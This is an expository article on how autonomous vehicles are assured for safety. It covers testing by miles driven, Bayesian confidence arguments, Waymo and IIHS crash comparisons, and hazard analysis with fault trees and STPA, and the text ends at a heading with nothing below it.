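# Assuring autonomous systems: testing, safety modelling and the separate treatment of system elements

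## What it means to assure an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that perceives its surroundings, chooses among goals and acts on them without a human in control. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example; others include drones, crewless vessels and some factory robots. Assuring such a system means building justified confidence that it is acceptably safe, both before it operates among people and throughout its use.

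Safety engineers can assure an autonomous system in two broad ways. In testing, they run the system, or part of it, on chosen or naturally occurring cases and observe what happens. In safety modelling, they reason from an explicit description of the system and its surroundings, using hazard analysis, probability models or proof. Developers of autonomous systems have relied mostly on tests of the complete machine. Gathering evidence about a car's perception, planning and brakes separately, then combining it into a claim about the whole car, could be cheaper and in some ways more convincing. We don't yet know whether this can work, and the answer depends largely on how the parts of these machines fit together.

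### Automation and autonomy

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, use five functions to distinguish autonomous systems from those that merely run without an operator, as a lift does. Perception identifies known kinds of object in raw sensor signals, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, along with the position and speed of each. Reflection combines these into a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and keeps the model current. Goal management selects, from predefined goals, a set that is compatible in the present situation, such as avoiding collisions, finishing an overtaking manoeuvre and reaching the destination. Planning works out the steering, motor and brake commands that serve those goals. Knowledge management stores concepts and facts for the other four functions, such as how hard a given type of car can accelerate, and adds to them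 as the system meets new situations.

A lift or a thermostat needs none of the five. It receives digital data and pursues a very simple goal by a fixed rule.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a looser definition, which counts any system that can operate independently of human control. This includes the automatic trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, which look closer to the lift on the five-function test. The railway has a good safety record, and McDermid and colleagues point to the physical barriers that keep people off the tracks and the signalling system that controls the traffic. A car on an ordinary road has neither advantage. Its surroundings change constantly, it can observe only part of them, and nobody has fully written down what it should do in them. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the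 way, but a driverless car has to make those decisions itself.

### A car brakes for a crate

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a crate comes into view in its lane. Perception must detect the crate in the camera and radar signals. Reflection adds it to the model of the road ahead, with a position and a speed of zero. Goal management prioritises avoiding a collision over keeping to schedule, and planning computes how hard to brake and whether to steer. The brakes carry out the command, the car slows, and the loop repeats with new sensor data. Sifakis and Harel say one loop should take about a tenth of a second for safe driving, in which time this car travels two metres.

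Illustrative round numbers show how the parts depend on one another. If the car needs five loops to confirm the crate and start braking, it travels 10 metres first. Braking steadily at rate *a* from speed *v* then takes *v*²/2*a*. At 20 metres per second, braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 400/12, or about 33 metres, so perception must report the crate from at least 43 metres away. On a wet road the tyres might manage only 3 metres per second squared, which raises the required detection distance to about 77 metres. The same perception system, with a dependable range of 50 metres, is therefore good enough on the dry road but falls far short on the wet one.

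Perception, planning and braking are elements of this car. An element, which many engineers call a "module", is a part with a defined task and a defined interface. The interface specifies what passes between two elements, in what form and how often. For example, perception might send planning a list of objects, with their positions, sizes and speeds, ten times a second. *Road vehicles* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for its car safety standard ISO 26262, similarly defines architecture as a description of the building blocks, their boundaries and interfaces, and the requirements assigned to each.

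A learned component is an element whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. Perception usually contains at least one. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) contrasts this modular arrangement with the end-to-end model, in which one learned component turns sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. An end-to-end car may have no list of objects to inspect.

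ISO 21448, another car standard, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle (ISO, 2022). Failing to brake for the crate is a hazard in this sense. A missed detection in the camera software is not yet a hazard, because the radar may still detect the crate. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard leaves the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk to society's moral standards, so deciding whether a system is acceptably safe is never a purely technical judgement.

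Two more concepts limit what a developer has to show. The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, including roads, speeds, weather and traffic. ISO also includes the car's own condition, such as what its sensors can currently perceive. A developer who excludes rain no longer has to meet the 77-metre figure, but must show that the car can recognise rain and get safely off the road. A scenario is a sequence of events described for use as a test case, such as a crate falling from a lorry 60 metres ahead at dusk.

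### What counts as assurance

The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property, with stated limits, conditions and uncertainty. For example, "On dry roads inside its operational design domain, at up to 72 km/h, the car stops short of any stationary object more than 30 centimetres tall, with a probability of at least p" is much closer to a claim than "The car is safe", which is too vague. Developers often set out the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

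Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in the place where people will use it. The guiding question in IEEE's *System Validation* is "Are we building the right system?" Suppose the specification requires a car's perception system to report every object more than 30 centimetres tall, and it does so without error. The system passes verification, but it fails validation if the car drives into a mattress 20 centimetres thick that has fallen off a van.

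Testing and safety modelling can each serve both purposes, and engineers should usually combine them because their weaknesses differ. A test shows what happened only in the cases that somebody ran, while a model can cover every case that fits its description but gives worthless results if that description is wrong. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly say in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that every type of evidence has limits (the coverage of tests, the accuracy of models, the subjectivity of reviewers), so reaching the necessary confidence may take several types. In *System Validation*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, Faisandier and Adcock list reliance on testing alone among the major pitfalls, because engineers have to build something before they can test it.

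The stopping-distance calculation above is a very small safety model. Its braking rate would come from track tests and its detection range from recorded drives. If hazard analysis then identifies wet leaves as a danger, the testers know what to measure next.

### From requirements to updates: the V-model

Conventional safety engineering spreads this work over the whole of development, which is usually drawn as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole system to the design of individual elements. The right arm runs up from tests of individual elements, through integration, to validation of the whole system. Each step on the right checks the step at the same height on the left. ISO uses the V as the reference process for ISO 26262.

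At the top left, engineers analyse what could cause harm and write requirements to prevent it. For the braking car, one requirement is to stop short of obstacles in the lane. There is nothing to test yet, so the evidence consists of analyses and reviews that record which hazards the team considered and which requirement addresses each. A semantic gap, meaning a difference between what the designers intend and what they specify in the written requirements, can also open at this stage, as it did with the mattress.

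During design, engineers divide the requirement among the system's elements. For example, perception must report objects from 50 metres away, planning must respond within half a second, and the brakes must slow the vehicle at 6 metres per second squared. A team may write each element's share as a contract, which states that the element guarantees a property as long as stated assumptions about its inputs hold. The evidence from this stage is a written argument, sometimes a proof, that the system will meet the requirement if every element meets its share.

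The elements are tested next. A brake rig measures deceleration, and code analysis can show that a conventional program follows its design. For a learned component, the evidence is mostly error rates on data the developers kept out of training. Ellis and colleagues advise choosing the measure to suit the unit under test. Inspecting the model or source code works better for single components, while checking only inputs and outputs is often better for the complete system.

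Integration joins the elements, often a few at a time, and yields evidence about how they interact, such as whether a message arrives late or a distance is in the wrong units. Much of this work takes place in simulators, where the evidence is only as good as the simulator's validity, meaning how well its results predict real-world results for the purpose of the test.

Finally, the whole car goes to the test track and the road. Faisandier and Adcock distinguish final validation, in conditions close to those of use, from operational validation, in the actual conditions of use. They hold that no earlier result is definitive, because a system that complies in one environment may not comply in the next. They also think it impossible to rely on a single check at the end, since nobody could trace the causes of whatever went wrong. On this view, evidence from individual elements is necessary but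 provisional.

The classical V more or less stops there, but a car in operation continues to produce incident records and data from run-time monitors, which check the system while it works and trigger a safe response when a condition is broken. Its makers may also update its software over the air, and they then need to re-examine earlier results about any element they have altered. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies have turned the V into a loop. Waymo treats its safety criteria as predictions until deployment, then compares them with the road record. Tesla runs new networks in customers' cars without giving them control, while more than 200 triggers flag apparent errors, and engineers use the flagged data for retraining. The paper adds that Tesla has not published its safety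 argument for then giving a network control of the car.

Sifakis and Harel would go further and drop the V. It assumes that engineers know the requirements at the start and can divide them among the elements, and that correctness can be built up from the parts to the whole. They object that real systems are mostly made by modifying and reusing older ones, and that dividing a global requirement among elements is hard even without machine learning. They concede that nobody has a rigorous replacement. Their objection is strong against using the V to schedule development, but weaker against using it to match evidence to the questions it helps answer. Ellis and colleagues use it in this second way, sorting assurance techniques by stage without recommending the process itself.

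### The 4+1 principles

The V describes an order of work. Hawkins and colleagues set out what that work has to achieve. They compared the software safety standards of several industries and distilled four principles, plus one that applies across all four. They illustrate each with real systems, several of which failed.

They start from the premise that engineers must write safety requirements for the specific ways software can contribute to a hazard, and that a general requirement for correct software is not enough. For example, some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100.

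The next principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement when they break it into detail. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. A sound high-level rule prohibited the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying in the air. The software treated the aircraft as on the ground only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel slid on the wet runway instead of spinning. While neither condition held, the software blocked the spoilers and reversers, exactly as specified. The pilots had no override, and two of the 70 people on board died.

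Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements, and that somebody must verify this. Investigators of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander thought a software error had probably shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that no requirement covered because it arose from the design itself or from a mistake in development. In August 2005, for example, a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew spurious warnings, and its autopilot issued dangerous commands. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had rightly ignored it. But a restart erased the record of the failure, and when the back-up accelerometer failed too, the software started using the first one again.

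The "+1" principle is that confidence in all of this must be proportionate to how much the software contributes to the risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. The two are independent enough that the software needed less evidence than it would have without a back-up. The primary flight computer on the Boeing 777 has no such back-up, and its makers went as far as using mathematical proof.

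All five principles remain reasonable for a driverless car, but they are much harder to follow when training data replace a detailed specification.

### Broken, or working and not good enough

Warsaw is the most instructive of the accidents above for autonomy, because nothing in the software broke. Car makers use two standards to separate hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise without one. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in the brake controller or a programming error that drops the command to brake. It sorts safety requirements into four integrity levels, A to D, with D the most stringent. The first edition, ISO (2011), expressly excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

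ISO 21448 covers the rest under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses systems that are free of such faults but still cause harm because the specification is incomplete or the technology is not capable enough. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although no part has failed. The system's perception is too inaccurate, and a particular circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes the weakness. The same kind of harm can occur if a working camera and a correctly running network classify the crate as a shadow at dusk.

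The boundary is not sharp. ISO grants that such insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but defends the separate standard on the ground that the remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against departures from it, but with a learned component that assumption is often the main thing in doubt. The practice is also still settling, and ISO 21448, listed in catalogues as *Road vehicles* (2022), has had the status "to be revised" since October 2025.

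Nobody can list every triggering condition in advance, so ISO has developers evaluate both known and unknown scenarios against a criterion for the remaining risk. One of its example criteria is an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, which developers can check most directly by driving.

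## Evidence from miles driven

Developers who check an accident rate by driving don't have to model the car, the road or the people on it. But serious accidents are rare even among human drivers, so a car has to drive a very long way before a clean record is strong evidence of a low accident rate.

### The distance formula

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It gets through one mile without such a crash with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. An assessor wants this probability to be no more than some small α, so that a car as bad as *p* could hardly pass the test by luck. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to α and solving for *n* gives

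*n* = ln(1/α)/*p*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the car must drive about 3/*p* miles without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2016, applied this to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, which makes *p* 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance falls to about 64 million miles, and at 99% it rises to about 422 million.

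Testing for more common accidents takes much less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. If German drivers have one collision every 3.85 million kilometres, the test needs about 11.6 million collision-free kilometres, which the same 100 cars could cover in four months.

These distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. The fleet would have to accumulate about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars, and longer if the fleet were safer than human drivers.

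"95% confidence" here means that a car with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have failed at least once in 95% of such tests, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. The formula also assumes that every mile is equally dangerous and that the car doesn't change, and neither is true. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a developer has driven too few miles even when every mile is counted in full, the claim is too optimistic.

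### A thousand times safer than people

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye put the rate for human drivers at one death per million hours of driving. They thought society would be unlikely to tolerate machines that killed people this often, and proposed a rate of one death per billion hours, using air bags and aircraft as models. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles.

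A short lemma supports this. If an event has probability *p* below 0.1 in each of 1/*p* independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). Since 1 − *p* is at least e⁻²ᵖ when *p* is this small, that probability is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. A car that causes one death per million hours on average therefore has at least a 13.5% chance of driving a million hours without killing anyone, and its record of deaths would then be the same as that of a car that never crashes.

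The lemma is sound, but it understates the problem. For very small *p*, the chance of passing by luck is close to e⁻¹, or 37%, so 95% confidence would require about 90 billion miles rather than 30 billion. The human fatality rate behind these figures is rough. One death per million hours at 30 miles per hour comes to 3.3 per 100 million miles, about three times the rate that Kalra and Paddock took from official statistics. The test is impossible mostly because it requires a thousandfold improvement on the human rate, which is a judgement about what the public will accept. Testing only for parity with human drivers would take very long but would be possible.

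Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then say that if a single line of the planning software changes, the test must start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new way to fail. They use this to argue for driving rules that engineers can verify by proof. For developers who keep updating their cars, I expect the need to restart the test to be a bigger problem than the lemma.

Older work on software reliability supports the worry. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are removed first. In data from some large systems,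 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Developers could count events more frequent than crashes, such as disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car tested on easy roads will have few disengagements, and that near-accidents may be a poor guide to accidents in rare, difficult cases.

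### Starting with some confidence

Both mileage calculations assume that nothing is known about the car before its first mile. Strigini finds this unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety. Bayesian inference can include that confidence in the calculation. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the car's possible failure rates, and updates it as the car accumulates miles. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and without any failures, the result depends heavily on the shape they choose.

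Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to avoid this problem. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs. A theorem then identifies which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim.

In the main example, the engineers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one, and before any road testing the assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it. The testing only has to support the claim that the car is no worse than a human driver. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the engineers' target and 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but driving is least likely to reveal it.

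The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim (90% confidence) and needs 19 to 1 (95%), so the evidence from driving has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, nearly the same as the classical formula gives.

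The whole saving therefore comes from the prior, and 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simulation, on verification of a simple back-up system that can stop the car without using machine learning, and on the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, though that history is short for driverless cars. With this prior, no amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the engineers' target, because the assessor has stated no belief about whether the car is safer than that.

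Under the same assumptions, a single death raises the mileage their theorem requires for human parity from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the stated beliefs allow that a car which meets its target may be almost perfect, and if so, a death is strong evidence that this car has missed it.

The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the car's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some logs record that it failed and not how. The paper shows that filling this gap with seemingly cautious assumptions can still produce dangerously optimistic claims. Even with a full log, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor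 had not made the car brake.

### Carrying old miles over to new software

Zhao and colleagues apply the same method to updates. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the parity claim, and its makers replace it with version B. If they are certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

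The different prior beliefs about A and B explain that last figure, absurd as it looks. The calculation for A started from a 90% prior belief that it met the engineers' target, while the one for B started only from the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with direct evidence about B could add it and might get a better figure.

So Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are right that old miles don't carry over automatically, but wrong to treat restarting the count as the only option. Restarting also isn't always the cautious choice. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about tests in which the software fails and engineers fix the fault. Restarting discards the failure along with the successes, so it is more conservative to keep both and assume that the fix made no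 difference.

Justifying 99% is the hard part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual practice of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. In its numerical example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The paper uses this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no worse. At that confidence, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter driving levels off.

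They leave software updates to future work. An update is harder to judge than a change of season, because weather records can show that summer is easier, but no comparable statistics show that new software is safer. Developers can replay recorded situations through both versions, though this reveals only differences that the recordings happen to trigger. They can also look at how often past releases that passed the same checks turned out worse. Updates are easiest to judge when they make a small change to a conventional program. Engineers may then be able to show exactly which outputs can differ and that the other elements will still receive what they need. Retraining a large network allows no such precise analysis. How many of the miles driven before an update still count as evidence therefore depends partly on how well the car's elements can be separated.

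### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Its June release, Waymo (2026), covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark. In the September release, which covers driving up to the end of June, the reduction is 95%.

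The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The published percentages and differences are enough to work out the counts behind the serious-injury figures, including those in Waymo's earlier release.

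| Record up to | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 |

The count stayed at three while the cars drove another 100 million miles. It might still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because with three crashes observed, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true average is about nine, which is still 85% below the benchmark.

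Less severe crashes, which are more numerous, show a similar pattern. Through June 2026, there were 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's air bag went off. Injury crashes at intersections fell most, with 15 compared to an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

All these numbers depend on the human benchmark. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead in at least one of those cities. Waymo also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Waymo cites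 an insurance study over 25 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all cars.

The results also apply only where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison get little or no snow, and Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Good results in five cities suggest that the cars would do well in a similar city, but they are weak evidence about mountain roads in winter.

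Finally, Waymo pools the miles from every software version, saying that splitting them would leave too few for each comparison. It notes that recent driving counts for more because the fleet has grown. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Even so, an average can hide a bad release. A version that drove 5 million miles and was no better than a human driver would still have about a 35% chance of causing no serious-injury crash.

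### An independent analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies report scrapes to the regulator that most drivers would ignore, so the IIHS read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. It judged 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged to be police-reportable.

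Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 police-reportable crashes. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years.

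IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024 and the sample was small, so the result is weak evidence of a problem there and doesn't show a benefit. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin, but they don't cover all police-reportable crashes.

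The institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, very close to Waymo's 82%. This agreement makes it less likely that Waymo's choice of method produced the result, but the two analyses aren't fully independent because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This may help explain why front-to-rear crashes have fallen least. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand can't continue as fleets grow, and IIHS wants better federal data before it trusts the system to monitor a large expansion.

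### Deaths

This evidence does not yet show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles and about 3.0 in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash over that distance, they would still be just short of the 275 million miles needed to claim parity at 95% confidence. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

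Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. A better benchmark might put the expected number somewhat above or below three, but it would still be small.

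There is good reason to expect autonomous cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because they have far fewer serious crashes, and alcohol and distraction don't impair their driving. But this is an inference from the usual causes of road deaths, and it could miss a rare kind of failure that only a machine would have.

### Before release and after

On the mailing list where Strigini was writing, Derek Jones called the 400-year calculation "silly" and asked why it assumed only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

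Strigini replied that this answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked how to justify allowing mass operation in the first place, and Jones's fleet exists only once somebody has allowed it. Strigini compared this with airliners. Most large types have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide at certification whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Flights before certification add almost nothing to the confidence that this decision requires.

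Waymo also bases each decision to release software on a safety case and uses the road record as a check afterwards. The record can help with the next decision, because every release that passes the company's checks and then performs well is some evidence that the checks work. Waymo's large fleet also produces new evidence quickly, driving more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new version, less than four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the version matched the human benchmark for serious injuries. The same test for deaths would take well over a year.

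During those weeks, passengers and passers-by bear the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose limiting it by starting with a small fleet and expanding only as safe operation builds confidence, so that few people are exposed while least is known about the car. But the first cars have no record of miles driven, so the case for deploying them has to rest on other evidence.

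## Evidence from hazard analysis, and why testing took over

Hazard analysis can begin before the car is built. Engineers describe the planned system, work out how it could hurt somebody, and trace each route to harm back to something they can change. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, note that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both recommend established methods for this, such as fault tree analysis and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts using fault trees treat an accident as the end of a chain of failures, while those using STPA treat it as a loss of control, which can happen even when no component has failed.

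### A fault tree for the braking car

The analyst starts from the event to avoid, here "the car does not brake for the crate", and works backwards to its causes. Causes that are each sufficient go under an OR gate, and causes that must occur together go under an AND gate. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until they reach events whose probability someone can estimate.

In a simple version of the tree, the car fails to brake if perception reports no crate, the planning computer crashes, or the brakes don't respond. Perception reports no crate only if the camera and the radar both miss it, and the brakes fail only if two separate hydraulic circuits both lose pressure. The tree shows that the computer is the only part whose failure alone can cause the accident, so an engineer might add a second computer.

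It also gives a number. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one crate in 100, the computer crashes in one emergency stop in a million, and each hydraulic circuit fails in one in 10,000. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when they are small, roughly add at an OR gate:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

The car fails to brake for about one crate in 10,000, almost always because of perception.

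Multiplying the two sensor figures is correct only if the camera and the radar miss crates independently. Suppose that it rains heavily for 4% of the driving, and that each sensor misses 20% of crates in that rain but still only 1% overall. The probability that it is raining heavily and both sensors miss the same crate is then 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016, which is already 16 times the figure in the tree.

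The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists this kind of independence among the assumptions behind traditional hazard analysis. Components must also behave the same in isolation as in the whole system, and failures must be random enough to have a probability. Leveson and Thomas think these assumptions were close to true of older electromechanical systems but that software and people don't satisfy them. A hydraulic seal wears out at some average rate, but a trained network normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its "failure rate" depends on which images it receives on the road. Calculated failure rates can be badly wrong even for hardware. The manufacturer of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

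A fault tree that contains only failures also leaves out the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, such as when every component works as designed but the car still mistakes the crate for a shadow. Analysts can add such events to the tree if they think of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) adapted fault trees so that a node can represent a pattern of errors over time in a particular scenario. This suits perception, because one missed frame may do no harm, but the car travels ten metres if it misses five in a row.

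### STPA on the same car

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. First, the analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the states of the whole system that could lead to them, such as the car failing to keep a safe distance from an obstacle. Second, they draw the system as a set of control loops. In this car, planning sends commands to the brakes, while perception and the wheel-speed sensors send information back.

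In the third step they take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the brake command, the results might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The crate is in the lane and planning sends no brake command |
| It is present when it should not be | Planning brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | On a dry road, planning first brakes when the crate is 30 metres away |
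| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Planning releases the brakes while the crate is still ahead |

The context matters in every row, because braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. Leveson and Thomas give every controller a process model, which represents the thing it controls, and many of the explanations involve an error in that model. Planning might release the brakes because the reflection function deletes any object that perception has not reported for half a second. Engineers could have written that rule to clear away false detections. If perception fails to detect the crate for five loops, reflection deletes it. Planning then releases the brakes because the lane is clear according to the information it has, even though every element has met its specification. The remedy is a new requirement to keep an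 obstacle in the model until perception detects empty road in its place.

Thomas (2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of the same pattern. Its software registered a landing while the craft was still 40 metres up. According to the *STPA Handbook*, engineers expected the landing legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements omitted this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. Its developers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor.

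*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle at the car supplier Continental and identified 24 kinds of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. *AV-SLAF*, a framework that extends STPA to the internal logic of a vehicle's modules, was used in a case study of autonomous port vehicles and produced 84 pairs, each made up of a performance limitation and a condition that triggers it.

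It is hard to tell from such counts how good an analysis is, because a longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily a better one. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. These cases are their most persuasive evidence, because they check the method against real accidents. However, Leveson developed STPA, so this account of the comparisons isn't independent.

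STPA also depends on what the analysts know. They have to draw the right control loops and think of the right contexts, and they produce a set of scenarios and requirements without probabilities. They can also stop too early. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) uses an expert analysis of an automatic emergency brake as its baseline. That analysis lists four unsafe control actions but leaves out the step that explains their causes, which is where most of the difficult questions arise for a car with learned perception.

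### Why developers test instead

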